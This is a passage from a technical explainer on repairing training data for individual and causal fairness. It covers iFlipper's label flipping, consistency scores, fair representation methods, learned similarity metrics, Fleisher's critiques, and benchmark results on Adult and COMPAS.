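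They tried a version with a penalty, in which labels could be fractions and the program improved them in small steps. It performed badly, and they suggest that the program can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small step improves even though a better one exists. But their formula is convex, so it has no such solutions. The more likely cause is rounding the fractions back to labels, which they also mention.

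### From fractions back to labels

iFlipper keeps the limit and temporarily allows labels to take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the task into a linear program. The paper follows a small example through the remaining steps. Persons 1 and 4 have the label 1, and persons 2 and 3 have the label 0. Each of the first two is similar to each of the others, with a weight of 1, and no other pairs are similar. All four similar pairs disagree, so the total error is 4. The limit is 2.

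One solution to the linear program changes the labels of persons 1 and 4 to 0.5, which counts as half a flip each, or one flip in total. Each similar pair now differs by 0.5, so the total error is 2. But rounding 0.5 up to 1 restores the original labels and their error of 4.

To round safely, iFlipper first reduces the number of different fractions. Suppose the program had changed the two labels to 0.1 and 0.9, which also amounts to one flip in total and gives an error of 2. Raising one value and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the total flipping unchanged. The total error changes at a constant rate until one of the values reaches 0, 1 or another label's value, so the two can be moved in at least one direction without increasing the error. Moving them that far removes at least one fraction. iFlipper repeats such moves, with unequal steps when more people share one value than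 the other, until only 0, 1 and a single fraction α remain.

In the example, the algorithm moves 0.1 and 0.9 together until both are 0.5. Moving them apart to 0 and 1 would have been better because it immediately gives a valid repair with one flip. The error is the same in both directions, so the algorithm cannot use it to pick the better one.

The next step, adaptive rounding, turns α into 0 or 1. Let M_0α be the total weight of the similar pairs with labels 0 and α, and define M_1α and M_01 in the same way. Then

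total error = M_01 + α × M_0α + (1 − α) × M_1α

The error changes linearly with α, so moving α to one end of its range cannot increase it. iFlipper rounds α to 1 if M_0α is no larger than M_1α and to 0 otherwise, regardless of α's value. In the example, M_0α is 4 and M_1α is 0, so both fractions become 0. This takes two flips and removes all the error, which is more than the user asked for.

Reverse greedy then undoes flips one at a time, starting with the one that adds the least error, as long as the total error stays within the limit. Restoring person 1's label raises the error to exactly 2, and one flip remains.

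| Stage | Labels of persons 1 to 4 | Flips | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Linear program | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary rounding | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Adaptive rounding | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reverse greedy | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |

The result always respects the limit, but it may not use the fewest flips possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that rounding α to 0 uses at most α × (N_1α − N_0α) more flips than the best solution, where N_1α is the number of labels that the program moved from 1 to α and N_0α is the number it moved from 0 to α. In the example this is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is exactly the number of unnecessary flips that rounding made. If a thousand labels had moved from 1 to 0.5, the bound would be 500, which is why the reverse greedy step matters. On the census data, the final number of flips was close to that of an exact solver. The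 linear program took about 154 seconds, adaptive rounding half a second and reverse greedy 13 seconds.

The method counts a flip the same in either direction, so accepting one of the rejected people in the example would have worked equally well. When similar people have different labels in unequal numbers, the method changes the less common label. Suppose an office accepted four men and rejected six women, all with the same qualifications. The method would reject the four men, because that removes every violation with the fewest flips. A user who objects to this could give more weight to flips from acceptance to rejection, and the program would still be linear. *GFLC* (2025) also uses a graph of the records to correct labels, but it favours flips that bring the groups' acceptance rates closer together, so part of its aim is group parity.

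### The consistency score

Repaired labels are only useful if the classifier trained on them treats new people consistently. Zhang and colleagues measure this on test records that took no part in the training. With h(x_i) as the prediction for person i and W as the similarity matrix for the test records,

consistency score = 1 − Σ W_ij × | h(x_i) − h(x_j) | / Σ W_ij

where both sums run over all pairs. A score of 1 means that all similar people get the same prediction. If a classifier reproduced the original labels of the four-person example, it would score 0, and if it reproduced the repaired ones, it would score 0.5.

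A high score is easy to reach when favourable decisions are rare. A classifier that accepts 5 percent of applicants at random gives two people different decisions only 9.5 percent of the time, so it scores about 0.905. One that rejects everyone scores 1. The score therefore means little without the classifier's accuracy and acceptance rate.

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, use another common version of the measure. It compares each prediction with the average prediction for that person's k nearest neighbours:

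1 − (1/n) × Σ | h(x_i) − average of h over i's neighbours |

For yes-or-no predictions, this amounts to counting disagreements with neighbours. For probabilities, disagreements can cancel, so a person with a predicted chance of 50 percent counts as perfectly consistent with two neighbours at 10 and 90 percent.

### Moving people closer together

Other repairs keep the labels and give each person new features, chosen so that similar people end up close together. A classifier trained on the new features will usually treat similar people alike.

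Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person as a mixture of a few typical people, called prototypes. Their method is known as LFR. If v_k is the k-th prototype, person x belongs to it with probability

P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

A person at distance 1 from one prototype and 2 from the only other belongs 73 percent to the first. Similar people have similar distances to every prototype, so they get similar mixtures. LFR chooses the prototypes, and the importance of each feature in the distance, by minimising a weighted sum of three quantities:

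- the error in reconstructing people's original features from their mixtures,
- the error in predicting their labels from the mixtures,
- the difference between the two groups' average membership of each prototype.

The last of these is a group-parity aim, and it can conflict with the others because removing information about the group also removes some information about the people in it. *Learning Fair Representations* presents the method as serving both group and individual fairness, but no term in the sum directly penalises treating similar people differently.

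Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, also use prototypes but drop the group-parity aim and penalise changes in distance instead. If x̃_i is person i's new record and x_i* the original record without the sensitive attributes, their method minimises

λ × Σ ‖x_i − x̃_i‖² + μ × Σ ( d(x̃_i, x̃_j) − d(x_i*, x_j*) )²

The first sum keeps the new records close to the old ones. The second, over all pairs of people, keeps the distance between their new records close to the distance between their non-sensitive attributes. The formula does not use the labels, so an organisation can use the same new features to predict different things. However, describing people through a few prototypes loses detail.

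In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), the same three researchers replace the distance with judgements that certain pairs of people are equally deserving. Their method, PFR, looks for new features z that minimise

(1 − γ) × Σ W_ij × ‖z_i − z_j‖² + γ × Σ F_ij × ‖z_i − z_j‖²

where W links people with similar records and F links people judged equally deserving. The two may have quite different records. An extra constraint prevents the method from placing everyone at the same point, which would otherwise be the perfect solution. According to Zhang and colleagues, PFR is the only one of the three methods that works with any similarity matrix. It is also fast. On the COMPAS data it took less than a second, iFlipper less than ten, LFR 13 minutes and iFair over eight hours.

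An organisation that uses new features also has to compute them for every future applicant. With iFlipper, it changes only the labels in the training data, and applicants' records go into the classifier unchanged. Neither approach guarantees equal treatment. A classifier's decision boundary can still fall between two people, however close they are in the new features. iFlipper relies on the classifier to extend the agreement between neighbours' labels to people who were not in the training data.

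### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Among recent methods that can act on the records, the one that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues propose is the most general. It treats features as heat that flows between similar people. In each round, everyone's features move towards those of their neighbours:

new features = old features − α × Δ × old features

The matrix Δ, computed from the similarity matrix, measures how far each person is from their neighbours. Take two people with test scores of 60 and 80 who are each other's only neighbour. With α = 0.25, their scores become 65 and 75 after one round and 67.5 and 72.5 after two. Eventually both would reach 70, so the user decides when to stop.

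The same process can smooth a trained classifier's scores instead of the features. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get a score, the two versions have the same form apart from a constant. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues therefore smoothed the scores, which takes less computing, so their experiments do not directly test a repair of the records. The method cannot even out differences between people in separate parts of the network unless the user adds artificial records to connect them. By linking everyone in a group to such a record, the user can pursue group parity as well.

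Most other recent work changes the training or the trained model. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) adds a penalty to training for each person whose predicted probability differs from the weighted average for their neighbours. It proves that if a classifier meets Dwork's condition for all pairs within a distance τ, no one's difference from that average exceeds the condition's constant times τ. The converse fails because differences between neighbours can cancel out in the average. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adjusts a trained network so that, for example, people whose weekly working hours differ by at most one get the same prediction whatever their sensitive attributes.

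Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, address a gap that affects data repair as well. Often somebody has judged only a few pairs of people, and a missing judgement does not mean that the two are dissimilar. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a model while penalising differences between the representations of people known to be similar, using the sum Σ S_ij × ‖z_i − z_j‖².
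2. It uses those representations to guess which other pairs are similar, and adds the likeliest to the list.

It also adds some pairs at random, because otherwise the guesses would rarely include people about whom nobody has made a judgement. Some of these random pairs will not be similar at all. iFlipper can either ignore pairs without a judgement or use guesses like these. Zhang and colleagues warn that if it uses guesses, its performance depends on how good they are.

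### Equal labels or equal chances?

Suppose 100 borrowers have identical records, and 70 of them repaid their loans. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,100 have different labels. With m = 0, iFlipper would flip the labels of the 30 who defaulted, because each label must be 0 or 1 and all 100 borrowers must get the same one. Dwork's condition is easier to satisfy. A classifier that gives each borrower a 70 percent chance of repaying meets it exactly, and can learn that figure from the original labels.

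After the repair, the classifier learns a repayment chance of 100 percent instead of 70 percent. This makes no difference to a lender who accepts everyone above 50 percent. But a lender who needs an 80 percent chance of repayment to break even would lend to all 100 applicants and lose money.

Giving neighbours the same label makes more sense when the labels are decisions. If an admissions office accepted 70 of 100 identical applicants, nothing in the records explains why it rejected the other 30. Zhang and colleagues have such cases in mind, since they assume that the people who label the data make biased mistakes. But the labels in two of their main datasets are outcomes. One records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other whether a defendant reoffended. Similar people have different outcomes because no dataset contains everything that affects income or crime. Police bias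 can distort the reoffending label, but disagreement between neighbours is not evidence that it did.

In other ways, iFlipper is more permissive than Dwork's condition. With a threshold of 3, two people who are 3.1 apart can have opposite labels without penalty, whereas Dwork's condition limits the gap between outcomes for every pair. iFlipper also allows some violations when m is above zero. But with m = 0, everyone connected by a chain of similar pairs must have the same label, even if the people at its ends have little in common.

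Measures of fairness also differ in whether they compare decisions or predicted probabilities. With a cutoff of 50 percent, two neighbours with almost equal probabilities can get different decisions, while two with probabilities of 55 and 95 percent get the same one. Zhao and Ng scored individuals by both kinds of measure and found the scores only modestly related on the census data and, in many settings, hardly related at all on COMPAS. iFlipper did much worse than Zhao and Ng's own method on the probability-based measure, which their method was built to improve.

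To give each borrower a real 70 percent chance of a loan, the lender has to hold a lottery, so identical borrowers can get different answers. Those who lose may not care that the odds were equal.

A repair could aim for equal chances by replacing the labels with fractions. Dwork and colleagues' linear program can assign fractions if the loss is disagreement with the recorded label, but it would still choose 100 percent for the 100 borrowers, because the expected number of disagreements is 30 at 100 percent and 42 at 70 percent. Minimising the squared changes to the labels gives 70 percent instead, and computers can solve that problem efficiently too. If a learning algorithm accepts only yes-or-no labels, the repair could split each borrower's record into two, one marked as repaid with a weight of 0.7 and one marked as defaulted with a weight of 0.3.

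## Who counts as similar to whom?

A repair that makes similar people's labels agree depends on the distance that defines "similar". Suppose that a lender has decided on three loan applications:

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $40,000 | 6 | north | approved |
| Beth | $41,000 | 1 | north | refused |
| Carl | $44,000 | 6 | south | refused |

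The distance between two applicants is the difference in their incomes in thousands of dollars, plus the difference in their years in the job, plus 3 if their postcodes differ. A very simple repair approves the k people nearest to each approved applicant. Small changes to the distance, or to k, change who benefits:

| Version | Ann to Beth | Ann to Carl | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, k = 1 | 6 | 7 | Beth's |
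| Income in tens of thousands, k = 1 | 5.1 | 3.4 | Carl's |
| No postcode, k = 1 | 6 | 4 | Carl's |
| As described, k = 2 | 6 | 7 | both |

If most people in the south of the town are Black, counting the postcode helps to keep Carl's refusal in place.

Engineers often divide each feature by its standard deviation so that the units no longer matter. But this also determines how much each feature counts when comparing people. A few very rich applicants would raise the standard deviation of income and so shrink the scaled income differences between everyone else, even though the presence of those few applicants has no bearing on how much income should count towards a loan.

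These choices matter more in some tasks than in others. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) found that the choice of distance made little difference to measured fairness in a hiring task, but more in fraud detection. *Individual Fairness under Uncertainty* (2023) tested values of k from 4 to 50 in a method that builds individual fairness into training. Predictions became clearly worse once k passed about 20 on the COMPAS data and about 15 on another dataset, so there is no standard value of k.

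### Proxies in the distance

Leaving gender out of the distance does not remove proxies for gender. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has taken a long career break, nearly all of whom are women. If the distance gives career breaks a large weight, people who took one are close to each other and far from everyone else. Neighbours then always have the same label, so the repair changes nothing and the consistency score is a perfect 1.

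If the distance left out career breaks, the same women would be neighbours of people the lender approved, and the repair would treat the refusals as violations. Nobody can tell from the data which distance is right, so the user has to decide whether a career break is a good reason to refuse a loan. This is the same kind of judgement as listing admissible attributes.

Leaving out the sensitive attribute can also prevent a correction. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a university that regards a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because the test may be biased and Black applicants typically have less access to preparation for it. A distance can reflect this similarity only if it includes race. The "awareness" in Dwork and colleagues' *Fairness Through Awareness* refers to this use of the sensitive attribute.

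### Asking people

Dwork and colleagues left the choice of distance to regulators or civil rights organisations. They also suggested taking one from a system for comparing cardiology patients, but Fleisher doubts that a medical system would contain the moral judgements that fairness requires.

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes asking a fair-minded expert, called an arbiter. Most people find it hard to say that two applicants are 0.37 apart, but easier to say which of two applicants is more like a third. The method therefore relies mainly on comparisons:

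1. Pick one person as a representative, r, and sort everyone else by distance from r, using questions of the form "is r more like x or y?"
2. Ask for the numerical distances of the first and last people in the list. If these differ by more than a chosen tolerance, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the same distance from r.
3. Estimate the distance between any two people x and y as | D(r, x) − D(r, y) |.

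Sorting 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, and there are far fewer numerical questions. Apart from the error the tolerance allows, the estimate in step 3 never exceeds the true distance. If x is 0.2 from the representative and y is 0.5 from it, they must be at least 0.3 apart. But the estimate can be much too small. Two people who are both 0.5 from the representative get an estimate of zero, although they could be as much as 1 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and takes the largest estimate for each pair.

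Underestimating the distance between two people is safe under Dwork's condition because it only tightens the limit on how differently a classifier may treat them. But it also makes people with little in common count as similar, so a repair that flips labels may flip one for no good reason.

The method also assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases and never contradicts herself or changes her mind. A relaxed version lets her answer "too close to call" and make limited errors in the numerical distances. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) raises the further difficulty that people's judgements may not fit any distance metric. An arbiter might put a paramedic 0.1 from a nurse and 0.1 from a taxi driver, but put the nurse and the driver 0.8 apart. With the nurse as the representative, step 3 puts the paramedic and the driver 0.7 apart, seven times the arbiter's own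 figure.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, need no numerical answers and allow for mistakes in the comparisons. They assume that an expert who is asked whether person i is more like j or k chooses k with probability

exp(d(i, j)²) / ( exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²) )

If the squared distances to j and k are 2 and 1, the expert correctly chooses k as the closer one 73 percent of the time. The method looks for the distance that makes the recorded answers most likely. Olson and colleagues trained classifiers to be fair by the estimated distance, and the fairness they measured changed by less than 1 percent when they switched to the true distance.

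However, they generated the answers by computer from the same formula, using random distances, so the experiment doesn't test whether people answer this way. In the synthetic datasets, the program also received answers to half of all possible questions about 120 people, or roughly 840,000 answers.

*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (2019) learns a distance from people's ratings of individual defendants, because such ratings may already exist, while comparisons between defendants usually do not. Using existing ratings would take less work, but they may well contain the bias that the repair is meant to remove.

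### Ignoring what predicts gender

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, learn a table of weights Σ for the distance

d(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ Σ (x₁ − x₂)

This formula can give more weight to some features, or combinations of features, and ignore others. The EXPLORE method needs pairs of people labeled as comparable or not. It assumes that two people at distance d count as comparable with probability 2 / (1 + e^d), which is 100 percent at distance 0 and 54 percent at distance 1. It then finds the weights that best fit the labels.

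For the census data, they also removed the direction that best predicts gender. Suppose a regression predicting gender gives standardized career breaks a weight of 0.6 and standardized working hours a weight of −0.8. If two people differ by 3 on career breaks and −4 on working hours, their whole difference lies in that direction, so the distance between them becomes zero. If they differ by 4 on career breaks and 3 on working hours, none of their difference lies in that direction, so the distance stays the same.

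This removes proxies for gender that deleting the gender column would leave in place. But it also discards relevant information when that information predicts gender, as strength does at the construction firm. It removes only the patterns the regression captured, so more complicated combinations of features may still reveal gender.

In the census experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues counted two people as comparable if they had the same income class and opposite genders, and as not comparable if they had different income classes. They used no human judgements. The resulting distance is a poor choice for repairing income labels because it treats people with different labels as dissimilar, so a repair would find fewer neighbours with different labels. If an employer underpaid a woman, the method would learn to treat her as not comparable with equally qualified men who earn more.

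Their other method, FACE, requires groups of examples that should all count as alike. It finds the directions in which the members of each group differ most and ignores differences along those directions. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They used 1,200 popular baby names as the group because a person's name should not matter when an employer screens CVs. After they removed 50 directions, five of seven unwanted associations were no longer statistically detectable, including those between African-American names and unpleasant words. The association of mathematics with men and the arts with women remained, perhaps because names do not reflect everything that language associates with gender.

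### Comparing people across groups

Sometimes a user trusts comparisons within each group but not between groups. PFR, the method from *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, can then link people with the same rank within their own group. It might link the top tenth of women with the top tenth of men, the next tenth with the next, and so on. The user needs a ranking for each group but not a common scale.

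Feldman and colleagues' repair of test scores uses the same idea, and both methods treat people with the same rank within their groups as equally deserving. A classifier that treated all linked people alike would accept the same share of each group, so this definition of similarity leads to demographic parity. It is reasonable if a biased test lowered every woman's score, but less so for an insurer ranking drivers by their accidents. If men have more accidents, the average man is linked to the average woman despite his worse record.

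Counterfactual situation testing adjusts the person instead of using ranks. Suppose that discrimination lowers women's salaries by $10,000, and that a lender has refused a woman who earns $40,000. Alvarez and Ruggieri construct her counterfactual, the record she would have had as a man, using the same steps as counterfactual fairness, and here get a salary of $50,000. They then compare women like her with men like her counterfactual:

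difference = (share refused among the k women nearest to her) − (share refused among the k men nearest to her counterfactual)

Suppose the lender refused four of the five women nearest to her, three of the five men earning about $40,000, and one of the five men earning about $50,000. The difference in refusal rates is 20 percentage points under ordinary situation testing and 60 under the counterfactual version.

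The result depends on the causal model. If discrimination lowered salaries by only $5,000, the right comparison would be with men earning $45,000. The causal model doesn't settle whether the lender ought to make up for what employers did. A lender might object that people repay loans from their actual salaries.

In the 2025 version of their work, Alvarez and Ruggieri extend the method to people who may face discrimination on several grounds. They distinguish between testing one ground at a time and changing all of them together, and find that separate tests can miss intersectional discrimination, which affects people because of a combination such as race and gender. Suppose a lender refuses 60 percent of Black women, 40 percent of Black men and of white women, and 20 percent of white men. If investigators require a difference of 30 points to establish discrimination, they will miss it when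 they change only race or only gender, which gives a difference of 20 points, but detect it when they change both, which gives 40.

### Is treating similar people alike enough?

Fleisher argues that individual fairness is a useful check but cannot define fairness, even with a good distance measure. Two counterexamples are a college that rejects everybody and a tool that raises every defendant's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Both treat similar people alike, yet those affected can reasonably call their treatment unfair.

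One could reply that such decisions are wrong in some other way, for example unjust. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, where they argue that fairness notions should rest on comparisons and that every violation of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. A college that rejects everybody treats no two applicants differently. Fleisher finds the reply unconvincing, because a capable applicant rejected for no reason would naturally complain of unfairness.

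The counterexamples matter less for data repair than for a definition of fairness. iFlipper changes as few labels as it can, so it would not reject everybody unless nearly everybody was rejected in the original records. But it would not correct such records either. If an office had rejected every applicant from a remote region, and those applicants resembled nobody else, the repair would leave all of them rejected.

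Fleisher also objects that Ilvento assumes only that the arbiters have no explicit biases, whereas psychologists have found that people also have biases they are unaware of. Asking more people helps only if their mistakes are random. If 100 arbiters all undervalue women's experience, averaging their answers will not remove the bias. Olson and colleagues' method has the same problem, because it treats wrong answers as random errors around a true distance. Fleisher suggests also checking statistics for whole groups, which may reveal a shared bias.

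The objection about prior moral judgements is more serious. Fleisher compares the university that adjusts Black applicants' test scores with another that prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Each university treats similar applicants alike under some measure of distance. The principle does not determine which measure is fair, so a person has to know a good deal about fairness before applying it.

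Fleisher accepts one reply to the objection, that a distance measure can still be used to collect people's moral judgements and help find decisions that conflict with them. Causal repair also needs prior judgements about which attributes are admissible, and group parity needs a choice of groups. The objection therefore counts against treating individual fairness as more fundamental than the alternatives, but it gives no reason to prefer those alternatives.

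Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Both have SAT scores of 1300. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, and the committee still cannot choose. Let A be an ideal applicant, B Bridget, C Claire and C⁺ Claire with the better score. Fleisher takes the committee's indecision to mean that

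d(A, B) = d(A, C) and d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺)

But Claire with 1320 is clearly better than Claire with 1300, so d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C). No numbers satisfy all three conditions.

The argument assumes that being unable to choose between two people means they are exactly equally far from the ideal. A repair that uses a similarity matrix doesn't need this assumption, because it can count Bridget as similar to Claire with either score without measuring how far any applicant is from the ideal. Fleisher considers a related solution, ranking people with ties instead of measuring distances, and notes that it would constrain decisions less.

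### What the consistency score misses

Any problem with the distance also affects the consistency score. If an organisation uses the same distance to repair its data and to test the classifier, a high score shows only that the classifier gives similar results to people who are close by that distance. The organisation could choose a distance that makes its decisions look fair. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that individual fairness becomes a very weak requirement under some choices of features and distance. In an extreme case, everybody is at distance 1 from everybody else, and Dwork's condition then allows any treatment.

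A classifier that rejects everyone gets a perfect score, and the score can also mislead about people who have few others like them. If a lender has only one applicant over 70, her five nearest neighbours may be people in their fifties with twice her income. A different decision for her then counts as inconsistent, and a repair may change her label to match theirs.

A distance threshold avoids such comparisons but may leave her with no neighbours. Zhao and Ng point out that a person with no neighbours gets a perfect score in their version of the measure, because it compares the person only with themselves. They recommend reporting how many people have real neighbours and giving a separate score for those who do. This matters especially for small minorities, whose members may have few similar people in the table.

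Zhao and Ng add that a person's score depends on who else is in the data. It can change when other applicants arrive, even if the person's record and prediction stay the same. An organisation that wants stable scores could compare each new applicant with a fixed reference population, but would have to choose that population.

Small errors in the records can also change the score. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) keeps the predictions fixed and moves each person's features slightly. If nobody moves by more than ε, the distance between two people changes by at most 2ε. A person's neighbours therefore stay the same if the gap between the farthest neighbour and the nearest non-neighbour is larger than 4ε. For example, if someone's tenth neighbour is at distance 1.00 and the next person is at 1.10, movements of less than 0.025 cannot change the ten neighbours, but larger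 ones might. In Maity's experiments, neighbours changed much more often on the COMPAS data than on the census data or a set of bank records.

Published consistency scores are hard to compare because the number of neighbours and the columns used to measure distance can vary, so the same classifier could get different scores. The consistency function in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, uses five neighbours by default and measures distance on whatever columns the user supplies. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also use five neighbours, Maity uses ten, and Zhang and colleagues use 20 for the census data.

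## What have experiments found about fairness and accuracy?

Researchers test most repairs in the same way. They split a public dataset into training and test records, repair only the training records, and train a classifier on them. They then measure the accuracy and fairness of its predictions on the test records. Many use five-fold cross-validation, which repeats this process five times with a different fifth of the records as the test set each time.

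### The shared datasets and their faults

Most of the published numbers come from four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year |
| Census-KDD | about 196,000 | whether a person had a high income |
| COMPAS | 6,000 to 7,000 | whether police arrested a defendant again |
| German Credit | 1,000 | whether a borrower is a good credit risk |

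In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more than 300 fairness papers that used Adult, the US census dataset from the earlier sections. They traced it to a 1994 survey and showed that its income cut-off of $50,000 makes it an unusual test. The median income that year was $26,000, and about 76 percent of people earned less than the cut-off, as did 88 percent of Black people and 89 percent of women. A program that predicted an income below the cut-off for everyone would be right about three quarters of the time overall, and nearly nine times in ten for women.

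An ordinary logistic regression correctly predicts the income category of 85 percent of people in the Adult dataset and 92.7 percent of women. Women's incomes are easier to predict because few women in the data are high earners, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the classifier serves them better. A classifier that Ding and colleagues trained on their own reconstruction of the data identified 58 percent of the white high earners but only 46.5 percent of the Black ones.

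The income cut-off also affects how much fairness seems to reduce accuracy. Ding and colleagues moved it between $6,000 and about $70,000 and applied three methods that aim at demographic parity, including LFR, the repair that describes people through prototypes. Parity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, so results on Adult, which uses $50,000, can understate the loss.

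Salimi and colleagues' claim that Adult records household income for married people now looks doubtful. To reconstruct the dataset, Ding and colleagues looked for survey variables that matched Adult's columns in every row. They found one for every column except native country and a survey weight, and they treat the income variable as each person's own income. Household figures should not have matched that variable, though Ding and colleagues do not discuss the household claim.

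Census-KDD adds less independent evidence than its size suggests because it is closely related to Adult. Ding and colleagues found Adult's source through Census-KDD's documentation. For COMPAS, ProPublica's journalists collected records of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and followed their arrests until March 2016, according to Salimi and colleagues. The label therefore records arrests rather than offences, so unequal policing can distort it. German Credit is small, and with a test set of 200 people, chance alone shifts a classifier's accuracy by about three percentage points, which is more than the difference between many methods.

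These faults are well known. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls Adult, COMPAS and a later version of German Credit a "*de facto* benchmark" despite their problems. It adds three tasks from the replacement data that Ding and colleagues released, which comes from a larger census survey and has 1.66 million records for the income task alone. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026), which concerns group parity, uses two of the replacement tasks. The main tests of causal and individual-fairness repair still use the old datasets.

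Testing a method on the replacement data can change how well it appears to work. When Ding and colleagues applied LFR to the national income task, the gap between white and Black people's rates of high-income predictions fell only from 17.7 to 16.6 points, while accuracy fell from 81.7 to 78.7 percent. Adjusting each group's cut-off after training reduced the gap to 0.3 points and left accuracy at 79.2 percent. LFR's effect also varied between states, from a 10 percent reduction in the gap to almost none. A classifier that satisfied parity in one state could violate it in another, although the gaps stayed stable over the five years studied.

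### How the tests score discrimination

Tests of causal repair mostly use the ratio of observational discrimination, or ROD. Salimi and colleagues introduced it because computing the effect of an intervention directly would require a causal graph. For people with the same values a of the admissible attributes that matter to the decision, it is

ROD(a) = [ P(O = 1 | S = 0, a) × P(O = 0 | S = 1, a) ] / [ P(O = 0 | S = 0, a) × P(O = 1 | S = 1, a) ]

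The ROD is the odds of a favourable decision in the advantaged group divided by the odds in the disadvantaged group. If an office accepts 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women with the same qualifications, the men's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, the women's are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the ROD is 2.25. A value of 1 means no measured discrimination, and a value below 1 means the difference favours the disadvantaged group.

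*CausalPre* averages this ratio over all values of the admissible attributes and then uses a normalised form:

normalised ROD = | log ROD |, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Here 0 means no measured discrimination. Taking the absolute logarithm gives 2.25 and its inverse, 0.44, the same score. The logarithm also changes what a percentage reduction means. If the rescaling divides by a constant, halving the score for the office above would lower its odds ratio from 2.25 to 1.5, and the men would still have clearly better odds. Salimi and colleagues use 0 for no discrimination in their main results but reverse the scale in a later comparison of their repairs, where 1 means no discrimination.

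The result also depends on how researchers combine the ratios. A plain average gives a combination of attributes that three people share as much weight as one that 3,000 people share. Salimi and colleagues instead used pooled odds ratios, a standard tool for combining medical studies. Pooling can hide discrimination that runs in opposite directions. In College I, one department admitted 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and the other did the reverse. Their odds ratios are 16 and 1/16. The common ways of pooling them give exactly 1, which would indicate no discrimination, while a plain average gives about 8.

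### What an accuracy loss means

Researchers measure accuracy in these tests as agreement with the test labels, which they usually leave unrepaired. If the labels are biased, a fairer classifier loses accuracy even when it makes better decisions. Suppose a test set of 1,000 applicants includes 50 qualified women whom an office rejected because of their gender. A classifier that accepts those women and gets everyone else right scores 95 percent, while one that copies the office's bias scores 100 percent.

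The causal tests since 2025 use AUC instead, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen favourable case above a randomly chosen unfavourable one. AUC has the same problem because it depends on the same labels. These figures measure how far a repair moves a classifier away from the recorded labels, and some of that movement may be intended.

### The first causal tests

Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin in 2019 on Adult and COMPAS with five-fold cross-validation and three types of classifier. On Adult, all their repairs lowered the ROD. The partial version of the repair that adds and deletes records best balanced fairness and accuracy, removing almost half of the measured bias and reducing accuracy by 1 percent. In most cases, the remaining bias was small enough to be due to chance.

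The same repair did worse on COMPAS than independent coupling and matrix factorisation. Salimi and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of admissible attributes, which means that each combination of their values covers many people and the logical problem for the solver grows very large. In some cases, a repair even raised accuracy on COMPAS, which they attribute to the repair preventing the classifier from learning chance patterns.

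They also used the ROD to examine the COMPAS tool itself. Among defendants with the same number of convictions and severity of charge, the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.9 for actual reoffending, which means somewhat higher odds for African-American defendants, and between 0.3 and 0.5 for the tool's high-risk scores. The tool thus roughly doubled the difference in odds found in the records.

Another experiment compared Capuchin with the parity repairs of Feldman et al. and Calmon et al., using versions of the data with fewer columns or broader categories. On Adult, all the methods reduced the ROD, and Capuchin kept more accuracy than the parity repairs. On COMPAS, the broader categories had already made the original ROD statistically insignificant. The parity repairs brought the groups' overall rates closer together but raised the ROD, so the classifier treated people with the same convictions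 and charges less equally. Some of these increases could have been due to chance.

Salimi and colleagues did not fully test the two parity repairs, because they applied them only to the training records and both are designed to transform new cases as well. A classifier trained on transformed features may behave badly simply because it is then given untransformed ones.

### Causal repair since 2025

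Later tests on larger data found that Capuchin's repairs often fail, so the 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest. *CausalPre* tests repairs on Adult, COMPAS and Census-KDD, using logistic regression, random forests (collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined) and neural networks. It counts a repair as invalid if a classifier trained on the repaired data discriminates more than one trained on the original data, or predicts worse than one trained after deleting the sensitive and inadmissible attributes.

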